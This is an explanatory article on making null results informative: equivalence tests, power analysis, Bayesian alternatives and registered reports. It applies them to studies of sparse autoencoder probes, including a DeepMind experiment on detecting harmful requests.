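# Informative null results in interpretability research: equivalence tests, power and registered reports

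## What makes a null result informative

A null result is a finding of no effect, no difference or no advantage. Such findings are common in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models. For example, a new tool may turn out no better than an older one, or a model may behave just as before after researchers switch off one of its components. A null result is informative if it rules out every effect large enough to matter, which requires precise measurements and a method that would have detected an effect if there were one. When the measurements are few or noisy, such an effect may still exist. Researchers in medicine and psychology have worked for decades on distinguishing informative null results from uninformative ones, and three of their tools (equivalence tests, power analysis and registered reports) have begun to reach machine learning.

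### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. They often score the probe by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Single activations rarely have a clear meaning. A model can pack in more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites this packing as the reason one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers train another network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to undo the packing. It rewrites the activations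 as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers intervene on the model to learn what it does use. In an ablation, they remove a component or a feature, for example by setting it to zero, and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on an input and on an altered version of it, then run it again on one of the two with a chosen activation copied from the other run. If the answer changes, that activation matters for the behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits rely on patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that explains how the model implements a specific behaviour.

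Ablation can produce a misleading null result however much data researchers collect. Models often have redundant pathways, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that this redundancy can make a feature the model uses look dispensable. When researchers remove the feature, another pathway supplies the same information and the output doesn't change. To guard against this, researchers include a positive control, a case with a known effect, to show that their method would have detected one. The other threat to a null result is imprecision, which statistical methods address.

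### Why a large p-value does not show absence

Researchers usually use a significance test to decide whether an effect exists. They calculate a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the true effect were zero and the other assumptions of the analysis held. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data would be unsurprising if the effect were zero, but with a small sample or a noisy measure, they might be just as unsurprising if the effect were large.

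Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, use heart rates to show how a non-significant result can be mistaken for evidence of no difference. The difference between two small groups of subjects has a p-value of 0.28, which could easily be reported as “heart rate did not differ between the groups.” Yet if differences of up to 3 beats per minute are too small to matter, these measurements cannot exclude a larger one. A second comparison, with many more measurements, is also non-significant, so the ordinary test does not distinguish it from the first, but its data do exclude any difference larger than 3 beats per minute.

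This mistake is common in psychology. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant finding. It estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles took the finding to mean that the effect was absent, while 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. The coding was strict and counted phrases such as "the groups were similar" as claims of absence. Still, none of the 599 articles stated how small an effect would have to be to be negligible.

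The harm from this mistake is harder to measure because a wrongly declared null looks exactly like a correct one. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) re-tested published null claims. It started with 279 claims from the abstracts of 158 articles, all published in the five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. More than 72% of the claims were flat assertions that did not mention statistical significance, effect size or a lack of evidence. For 135 of the claims, in 81 articles, Fitzgerald could reproduce the 876 underlying estimates from public data and convert them to common scales. Fitzgerald then tested whether each estimate could rule out effects beyond a generous limit, either 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome or a partial correlation of 0.1, which is larger than a quarter of all published effects in economics.

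For the average claim, 36.1% to 38.5% of the estimates failed an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, and 60.9% to 63.3% failed with a limit of 0.1 on the correlation. The ranges reflect different ways of weighting claims and articles. The failures were due more to imprecision than to large estimates. Nearly a third of the estimates came from analyses with less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Fitzgerald also surveyed 62 researchers, whose median answer was that a failure rate of about 13% would be acceptable at the correlation limit. Getting the rate that low would require treating a correlation of 0.317 as practically zero, and nearly three quarters of published effects in economics are smaller than that.

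*Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2025) re-examines a trial with about 400 people in Chennai, India, which gave participants 27 extra minutes of sleep a night and reported "no detectable effects" on cognition, productivity, decision making or well-being. Of the trial's null estimates, 28% could not rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 71% could not rule out a correlation of 0.1.

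Fitzgerald's failure rates indicate that, for a typical null claim in the best economics journals, roughly a third to two thirds of the estimates offered as support are too weak to support it. The rates alone do not establish Fitzgerald's further conclusion that many of these claims are likely false negatives, because an estimate that fails an equivalence test is inconclusive and the true effect may well be tiny. As Fitzgerald acknowledges, a single limit for all of economics is also not tailored to any particular question.

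### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher chooses an equivalence margin, δ (delta), which is the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the procedure for psychologists.

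Write μ for the true difference. There are two null hypotheses, one for each direction in which the difference could be large enough to matter:

Lower null: μ ≤ −δ

Upper null: μ ≥ +δ

Suppose the data are n paired differences, for instance the AUC of probe A minus the AUC of probe B on each of n datasets, with mean d and standard deviation s. The test statistics are

t(lower) = (d + δ) / (s/√n)

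t(upper) = (d − δ) / (s/√n)

Both t(lower) and t(upper) are ordinary t statistics, which measure the distance from the observed mean to a reference value in units of standard error. The reference value is usually zero, but here it is −δ for t(lower) and +δ for t(upper). Let c be the 95th percentile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 1.645 in large samples. The researcher rejects the lower null if t(lower) is above c, and the upper null if t(upper) is below −c. Equivalence requires both rejections, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

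For two independent groups, the numerators keep the same form and the denominator becomes √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). Pairing usually gives a more powerful test because the variance of paired differences is s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂, where r is the correlation between the two measurements. If both probes score high and low on the same datasets, most of the variation cancels.

Researchers can run both tests at the 5% level without a correction. A declaration of equivalence is false only if the true difference lies outside the margins. In that case one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the researcher would have to reject it to declare equivalence, which happens at most 5% of the time.

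A confidence interval gives the same decision. By rearrangement, t(lower) is above c exactly when d − c·s/√n is above −δ, and t(upper) is below −c exactly when d + c·s/√n is below δ. Both tests therefore reject if and only if the interval d ± c·s/√n lies between −δ and δ. Since c cuts off 5% in each tail, this is the 90% interval, not the 95% interval that most papers print. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend reporting this interval next to the margin, because it also shows how the decision depends on the margin and the direction of any remaining difference.

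An equivalence test does not replace the ordinary test of zero. Researchers can run both, and there are four possible outcomes.

| Ordinary test | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Significant | Any effect is smaller than the margin |
| Significant | Not significant | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Significant | Significant | There is an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |
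| Not significant | Not significant | Inconclusive |

Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* illustrates two of these rows with one pair of means. Researchers tire some participants by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to show that this did not affect their mood. Mood averages 4.55 in the tired group and 4.87 in the control group, and the researchers regard half a point as the smallest difference of interest. With 15 people per group, the ordinary test gives p = 0.42, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35. Because it extends below −0.5, the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the ordinary test and the equivalence test are both significant, so mood did differ, but by less than half a point.

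Passing an equivalence test does not show that an effect is exactly zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical reform, treats "negligible" and "exactly zero" as separate claims that need separate methods. The textbook chapter advises against writing "no effect" even after a successful test, and recommends stating the range of effects that the data exclude.

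Much depends on the margin, which has to come from outside the data. Sometimes it can be based on a measured threshold. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the change at which patients with back pain begin to say that they feel slightly better. In other cases, which are closer to interpretability, the margin comes from a proposed mechanism. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that acidity would have to shift by about 0.3 pH units to cause so large a loss. A researcher could set the margin at a cautious 0.1, and a measured shift within that margin would count against acidity as a sufficient explanation.

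Many null claims are one-sided. A researcher who claims that a new method does not help by more than δ does not also need to show that it does no harm. They only need to reject the upper null, μ ≥ δ, which they can do if the upper end of the 90% interval lies below δ, however low the lower end is. Non-inferiority tests, common in medicine, apply the same idea in the other direction, to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than δ. The researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because picking the easier side afterwards raises the error rate.

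### Two probes on 50 datasets

Suppose a researcher compares two probes on 50 datasets. The mean difference in AUC is 0.004 in favour of probe A, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the standard error is 0.04/√50, or about 0.0057. An ordinary t-test gives t = 0.71 and p of about 0.48. It would be careless to conclude from this result alone that the probes are equally good.

With 49 degrees of freedom, c is 1.68, and the 90% interval runs from about −0.0055 to 0.0135. If 0.02 is the smallest difference that would affect anyone's choice of probe, the interval fits inside the margins and the probes are equivalent; the larger of the two p-values is about 0.003. If the smallest difference that matters is 0.01, the upper end of the interval exceeds the margin. The lower null is rejected (p of about 0.008) but the upper null is not (p of about 0.15), and since the ordinary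 test was not significant either, the result is inconclusive. The data also fail to establish the one-sided claim "probe A does not help by more than 0.01", because the upper end of the interval is above 0.01. The smallest margin these data could have passed is 0.0135, but a margin computed afterwards is an exclusion bound, not a declaration of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) maintains this distinction throughout.

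More data could settle the question. If the same mean and standard deviation had come from 800 datasets, the interval would run from 0.0017 to 0.0063. Probe A would then be better than probe B (p of about 0.005), but by too little to matter at either margin.

### Power and sample size

Power is the probability that a study reaches a given conclusion when that conclusion is true. In the example, an ordinary test on 50 datasets would detect a true difference of 0.01 only about four times in ten, which is why its silence means so little. An equivalence test has a power of its own. If the true difference is zero and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, then approximately

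power = 2Φ(δ√n/σ − 1.645) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 80% power the Φ term has to equal 0.90, because the estimate can stray over either margin and the 20% risk of failure divides into 10% on each side. The 90th percentile of the normal distribution is 1.282, so δ√n/σ must reach 1.645 + 1.282, and squaring gives

n = 8.56 × (σ/δ)²

With σ at 0.04, a margin of 0.02 requires 35 datasets and a margin of 0.01 requires about 137, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed. With the 50 datasets in the example, the test had a power of about 94% at the wider margin but only about 10% at the narrower one, so the inconclusive result at 0.01 was very likely even for two probes of identical quality. A one-sided claim lowers the constant to 6.18, so 99 datasets suffice for a margin of 0.01.

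These figures assume a true difference of exactly zero, which is the most favourable case. If probe A is better by 0.004, showing with 80% power that its advantage is below 0.01 takes about 275 datasets, twice as many as when the true difference is zero. In his chapter, Lakens warns against assuming zero to get a smaller sample when there is good reason to expect a small effect, because the study is then more likely to be inconclusive.

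Knopov and Shvai examined an earlier study by Knopov that had compared two ways of training a type of image model, with two training runs for each. The average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, yet an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. Given how much the runs varied, Knopov and Shvai calculate that this design had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that 80% power would take twelve runs per method even if the methods were identical. The figure of twelve is uncertain because it relies on a variance estimated from only four runs, and its 95% interval is 4 to 3,542 runs.

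Their analysis also shows why the choice of what to count as one observation matters. Scoring each run on more test images reduces the noise from the choice of images, but not the variation between training runs. The unit of analysis for a claim about training methods is therefore the run, so n was two per method, even though the test sets contained many thousands of images. Likewise, n in the formula for the two probes is the number of datasets, regardless of how many examples each contains.

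After a null result, researchers sometimes recalculate power using the effect they observed. This adds nothing to the p-value, because the ratio of the observed effect to its standard error determines both. In a large sample, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an "observed power" of about 50%, and a higher p-value always corresponds to less. The probe example, with a p-value of 0.48, has an observed power of about 11%. By this measure, every non-significant study looks underpowered, even one large enough to show that the effect is close to zero. A power calculation is useful for an effect size chosen on other grounds, such as the margin. After the data are collected, the confidence interval shows how precise the study was.

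### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian statistics offers two other ways to support a null conclusion. The first is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the effect is zero, divided by their probability if it is not. A value of 5 means that the data are five times as likely under no effect, and a value near 1 means that they barely favour either hypothesis. The Bayes factor measures evidence for the null directly, but the researcher has to specify beforehand how plausible each possible nonzero effect is. In the probe example, suppose that the true difference, if there is one, follows a normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation of that distribution is 0.01, the Bayes factor is about 1.7 in favour of no difference. If it is 0.05, the Bayes factor is about 6.9, because the same small observed difference is stronger evidence for the null when the alternative predicts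 larger differences.

The standard Bayes factor also tests whether an effect is exactly zero, not whether it is negligible. In the version with 800 datasets, it would favour a real difference (by nearly 4 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02) while the equivalence test would show that the difference is below 0.01, and both results would be correct.

The other Bayesian route is closer to TOST. The researcher defines a region of practical equivalence, which serves the same purpose as the margins, combines prior beliefs with the data, and checks whether the interval of most credible values falls inside the region. With a flat prior and an interval of the same width as TOST's, the result is identical. An informative prior helps when data are scarce and earlier evidence is good. Lakens objects in his chapter that nothing in the Bayesian approach fixes the width of the interval, so anyone who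 uses it to make yes-or-no claims should still work out how often those claims will be wrong.

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, found in simulations that Bayes factors, regions of practical equivalence and equivalence tests lead to a conclusion of equivalence almost equally often when their thresholds are set to give the same error rates. Under those conditions, the Bayesian procedures lose the power advantage that advocates have claimed for them. None of these methods can firmly establish a null from a small, noisy dataset. For most studies, the choice of method matters less than the sample and the definition of an effect worth caring about.

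### Fixing the plan in advance

All these methods assume that the researcher did not choose the margin, outcome or analysis to suit the results. Readers can check this against a pre-registration, a dated public record of the hypotheses and analysis plan made before anyone knows the results. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the study before it is carried out. At stage 1, reviewers assess the question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, and can ask for a larger sample or a better control. If the plan satisfies them, the editor accepts the article in principle. At stage 2, after the study, reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan, marked any extra analyses as exploratory and drew conclusions that the data support. The journal cannot reject the article because the result is null. A comparison cited by Patra and Jha found that registered reports in psychology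 report null results far more often than ordinary articles do. Several journals also require a sample large enough to demonstrate the absence of an effect as well as its presence, which can mean a power analysis for an equivalence test. Fitzgerald warns that, with pre-registration alone, a researcher who wants a null result can register a margin so wide that almost any result would pass. Fitzgerald proposes taking the margin from a survey of independent experts. Stage 1 reviewers can also object to the margin while the study can still change.

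## Sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that read SAE features with probes that read a model's raw activations. The SAE probes had no consistent advantage across 113 classification datasets. The researchers did not set an equivalence margin or run an equivalence test, but they published enough detail to estimate roughly how large an advantage their data exclude.

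### Why SAE features might help a probe

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers cannot check directly whether an SAE has found them. Most had instead measured how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but an SAE can do this well without helping anyone understand the model. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because it is a practical task on which good features ought to help. They knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed on a practical task, although Google DeepMind ran a parallel one.

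A probe trained on raw activations has to find the right direction among thousands of dimensions, and with few or unreliable examples it can easily settle on a wrong one. If the SAE already has a feature for the concept, the probe only has to pick it out. However, an SAE loses some information when it rewrites the activations, so with plenty of clean data the raw activations should win. The researchers therefore looked for an advantage in four harder regimes:

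- **Scarce data.** They trained probes on between 2 and 1,024 examples, in 20 steps.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, in 19 steps.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested the probes on clean labels.
- **Covariate shift.** For eight datasets, they tested the probes on a different kind of input from the one used in training. For example, they translated the text into another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

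The datasets cover very different questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and a public collection of SAEs for it. The researchers took the layer 20 activations at the last token of each prompt. To build an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. They used both feature counts with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, which gave six SAE probes per dataset.

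The researchers compared the sparse autoencoder probes with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each method.

### The quiver of arrows

A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data may find an advantage that is only due to luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods using validation data, which they kept separate from the training and test sets. They called this the "quiver of arrows", where the quiver is a practitioner's toolkit and each method is an arrow.

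For each dataset, they first picked the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The gain from SAEs is the difference:

gain = test AUC of the method picked with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method picked without them

The gain is negative if an SAE probe wins on the validation data and then does worse on the test data. It is exactly zero if the same baseline wins both times.

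In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the mean test AUC fell slightly. With scarce data or imbalanced classes, it picked SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, but the mean still did not improve. The procedure does not work for label noise, because the noise also corrupts the validation labels. The researchers therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no average advantage.

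In a direct comparison under covariate shift, logistic regression usually generalised better than SAE probes. One SAE feature detected "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a single SAE, leaving out those on covariate shift and interpretability. SAE probes again had no advantage on average, though they did better on a few individual datasets than they had on Gemma.

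The quiver measures what a practitioner could gain, which depends on the selection step as well as the probes. With 1,024 training examples, the validation set has about 205. An AUC of 0.9 measured on 205 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.02, so the selection step will often fail to identify a probe that is better by 0.01. Each extra candidate could also get a high validation score by luck. The researchers acknowledge that adding a batch of SAE probes may therefore put SAEs at a disadvantage, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still did worse.

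Other choices favoured either the SAE probes or the baselines. The researchers used average test results to decide which SAEs and how many features to use, which slightly favours SAEs and so makes a negative finding more convincing. They also broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Most methods had a perfect validation score on the smallest training sets, so some of the 40 selections reflect this rule and not better performance. But they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, one reader proposed letting every method compete at several layers. The reply was that the choice of layer did somewhat favour the baselines, but that changing it would probably make little difference.

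### How large a gain the data exclude

Kantamneni and colleagues plotted 95% confidence intervals for the average gain in the harder regimes and described the result as "no meaningful improvement", but they did not define how large a meaningful improvement would be. They claim only that SAE probes do not help, so a one-sided test is enough.

For a one-sided test with 80% power, n = 6.18 × (σ/δ)², so 113 independent datasets can exclude a mean gain of

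δ = σ × √(6.18/113) = 0.23σ

if the true mean gain is zero. Suppose the gains have a standard deviation of 0.05 across datasets. The study could then exclude a mean gain of about 0.012. Since the observed mean in standard conditions was slightly negative, the upper end of the 90% interval would be below 0.008.

The standard deviation of 0.05 is an assumption, but the published results allow a better estimate for the direct comparison. In an appendix, Kantamneni and colleagues list the AUCs of several probes in standard conditions for 46 datasets, although the caption mentions 60. The probes include logistic regression on raw activations and a probe on an SAE with about 408 active features per input, both at the last token. The SAE probe's AUC is lower by 0.015 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.018, about a third of the assumed value. Its AUC is higher on one dataset,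 equal to three decimal places on nine, and lower on 36.

The 90% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.020 to −0.011, which excludes any average advantage for this SAE probe. The result is therefore evidence of a disadvantage rather than a null result.

The same table shows a ceiling effect. On 21 of the 46 datasets, logistic regression already has an AUC of at least 0.99, so no method could improve on it by more than 0.01. Averaging over all 46 also obscures the SAE probe's losses on the other 25, where it is behind by a mean of 0.025. This is another reason the harder regimes matter, since scarce data and noisy labels lower the baselines and leave room for a better method.

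The gains from the quiver are harder to interpret because most of them are exactly zero. In standard conditions the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and on the other 99 the extra candidates changed nothing. For the mean gain over all 113 datasets to reach 0.01, the gains on those 14 would have to average about 0.08. A gain of 0.02 on each of the 14 could well matter to someone working on those tasks, but it would raise the overall mean by only 0.0025. Anyone who set a margin of 0.01 for the overall mean would therefore dismiss large gains on the datasets where practitioners would use SAE probes.

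The zeros also make the study look more precise than it is. If the gains on the 14 datasets vary about as much as the differences in the appendix, the standard deviation over all 113 is about 0.006, and the study could exclude a mean gain of 0.0015. But this is equivalent to excluding an average gain of 0.012 on the 14, which those datasets could roughly do on their own. The 99 zeros show how rarely a practitioner would pick an SAE probe but provide no information about how much it helps when picked.

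### Whether the datasets are independent

The formula treats the 113 datasets as independent, but many of them are closely related. In 21 datasets, the task is to detect a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". Others come in sets of three, such as the New York boroughs or the news categories from a single source. An SAE that does badly on one of these tasks will probably do badly on similar ones too.

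Suppose the datasets formed groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the gains in each group. They would then carry as much information as about 38 independent datasets. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the smallest mean gain the study could exclude would rise from 0.012 to 0.020. The disadvantage in the direct comparison would remain after such an adjustment. If the 46 datasets counted as only 15, the upper end of the interval would still be about −0.007.

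Adding more datasets cannot remove variation that all of them share. Every probe in the main experiments reads the same layer of the same model, and the SAEs come from one collection. An SAE that trained badly by chance would lower the results on every dataset. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives an idea of how much results vary between training runs. It includes SAEs for a smaller Gemma model, each trained with five random seeds and scored on 113 probing tasks from the study. In one configuration, the mean AUC had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.004 for single-feature probes and 0.002 for five-feature probes.

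These numbers are small, but the standard error would be only 0.0017 for 113 independent datasets with a standard deviation of 0.018. At that precision, the training seed matters as much as the choice of datasets.

The unit of analysis therefore depends on the claim. The dataset is the unit for claims about these particular SAEs on similar tasks, and the study has dozens of datasets even after allowing for their similarities. If the claim is about SAEs in general, the unit is the trained SAE or the model. The main experiments use one model, and the replication adds a second.

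Another of the study's null findings is much less informative. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, released over about 14 months, and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only eight points, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a substantial improvement over time.

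### Averages and niches

The average suits someone who wants a default method for many unrelated tasks, but it depends on which datasets are included. The 113 datasets are not a random sample from any population. Kantamneni and colleagues had originally gathered them for other purposes, and nearly a fifth are phrase-detection tasks. Someone who works on one kind of problem needs to know whether SAEs help there, and an average close to zero is compatible with a large benefit on a few tasks.

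The appendix gives some evidence on this, with results for six SAE probes and three baselines on each of the 46 datasets, including versions that combine information from all the tokens in a prompt. Choosing the best SAE probe and the best baseline by test AUC should favor the SAEs, which have twice as many candidates. Yet the largest SAE advantage on any dataset is 0.011, on a task about true and false common-sense statements. So there is no sign of a type of dataset where SAEs help much in standard conditions.

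Results for single datasets are noisy, however. An AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.012 with 1,945 balanced test examples, the average size in the study, and about 0.05 with 100, the minimum. This noise can hide a real advantage on one dataset or create a false one. If all 113 true gains were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.012, the largest estimate would still average about 0.03. A researcher who finds an apparent advantage on one kind of dataset in these results would have to confirm it on new datasets of that kind. If the gains on such datasets had a standard deviation of 0.018, about 20 independent datasets would be enough to exclude an average gain of 0.01 with 80% power.

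Kantamneni and colleagues looked closely at two settings where SAE probes might have an advantage. The first was text in which the relevant information is spread over many tokens. A team at Anthropic had used each feature's maximum activation over the whole prompt and reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens this way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

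But the baseline used only the last token. The researchers built a fairer one that learns how much weight to give each token and predicts the property from the weighted average. When both the SAE and baseline methods could choose between last-token and combined probes, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in the appendix, so the apparent SAE advantage and its partial disappearance both depend on a small number of datasets.

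The second niche was mislabelled data. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature often activated on sentences that looked wrong but were labelled "grammatical". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label for 25% of them. A classifier using only this SAE feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the disputed sentences. However, the two had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the SAE classifier must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. Logistic regression could also reveal the labelling errors, since many of the sentences on which it most confidently disagreed with the label were clearly ungrammatical.

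### Why the negative finding is credible

The study's main strength is the effort put into its baselines, as the multi-token case illustrates. Kantamneni and colleagues report that some of their early conclusions favoured SAEs until they tried better alternatives. A formal equivalence test would not have corrected this, because even a precise estimate of the SAE's advantage is misleading if the baseline is weak. The number of tasks, the selection on validation data and the second model also make it unlikely that the result is due to one dataset or one lucky comparison.

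The design lacks a positive control, a task on which SAE features are known to improve a probe. Without one, it is unclear whether SAEs failed because they found the wrong features or because even the right features would hardly help. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest experiments on models trained to play board games, where the true features are known. They also note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness and that someone might find a better way to build SAE probes. They describe the study as "a single rigorously evaluated datapoint" rather than a case against SAEs in general.

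### What later probing work found

Synthetic data partly supply the missing control. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features. Ordinary logistic regression probes detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 score of 0.974, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Mislabelled or unusual text cannot explain this gap, because the data contain no text and the labels are correct by construction. But the probes were trained on 2 million examples, and SAEs have least to offer when data are plentiful, so the result does not show how the two compare when data are scarce.

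Differences in baselines may also help explain conflicting results. Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE classifiers outperformed probes on raw activations, but their baselines used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* agrees that stronger baselines shrink the advantage, but cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to baselines, because the two studies also differed in their models, data, feature selection and classifiers.

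Evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that SAE evaluations have relied mainly on clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may underestimate the practical value of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels on all 113 datasets, so the criticism applies mainly to their covariate shift tests, which used only eight. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that SAE features improved generalisation to unfamiliar data, the opposite of the result for language models.

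Linear probes can outperform sparse autoencoder probes and still generalise poorly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both methods fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce the same activation. If those combinations need different labels, no linear probe can label them all correctly.

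Developers can test new SAEs on the study's tasks with the Python package *SAE Probes Benchmark*, available on PyPI. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the 113 datasets to evaluate a new SAE that transforms the activations before extracting features. On another benchmark of 36 classification tasks, their SAE beat both existing SAEs and raw activations when each probe could use only a few features or dimensions. This limit puts raw activations at a disadvantage because their individual dimensions rarely have a clear meaning.

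On the 113 datasets, the new design was only marginally better than existing SAEs, and an older design beat it in one comparison. Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. Their results on the original datasets give little support to that claim, and they acknowledge that those results are consistent with the earlier finding.

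## Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder results and publication bias

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes had failed on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought the material was a poor fit for a paper, so they published it as a forum post, along with several smaller findings. They also announced that the team would do less SAE research. A well-known team can expect people to read its negative results wherever it posts them, but if other teams leave theirs unpublished, readers of the interpretability literature will overestimate how well the field's tools work. There are reasons to suspect such a publication bias, but nobody appears to have measured it.

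### Detecting harmful requests

The team had put much of its effort into SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already allow something that simpler methods do not.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent from a model's activations, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They expected SAEs to help because probes can make two kinds of mistake on new data. A probe can learn patterns that hold only in its training examples, which more data will correct. It can also learn a spurious correlation that holds throughout the original data source but not elsewhere, and testing on held-out examples from the same source does not expose this. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to avoid such correlations and rely on the main concepts.

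The DeepMind team took harmful training requests from the public dataset HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, also public. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and had two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations. The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

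A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on in-distribution test data, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set. The Google DeepMind team had predicted that the SAE probes would do better than the linear probe on that set.

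The original SAEs' training data did not include the model's side of conversations, so the researchers fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data to make the comparison fairer. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the activations as reconstructed by the SAEs. On familiar data, these probes scored within 0.003 of probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs. The SAEs therefore lose information that matters mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

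SAEs did help the team to clean its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two training datasets, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the linear probe, which also benefited from the cleaning, although they think they could have found the same problems without SAEs.

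### What the experiment could show

The linear probe's AUC of 0.999 left room for an improvement of only 0.001, so the experiment could not have shown an SAE advantage of any practical size. It could only show whether SAE probes came close to the linear probe, and the team would have found a close result encouraging. The main finding, as in the direct comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, is therefore that SAE probes performed worse, which is not a null result.

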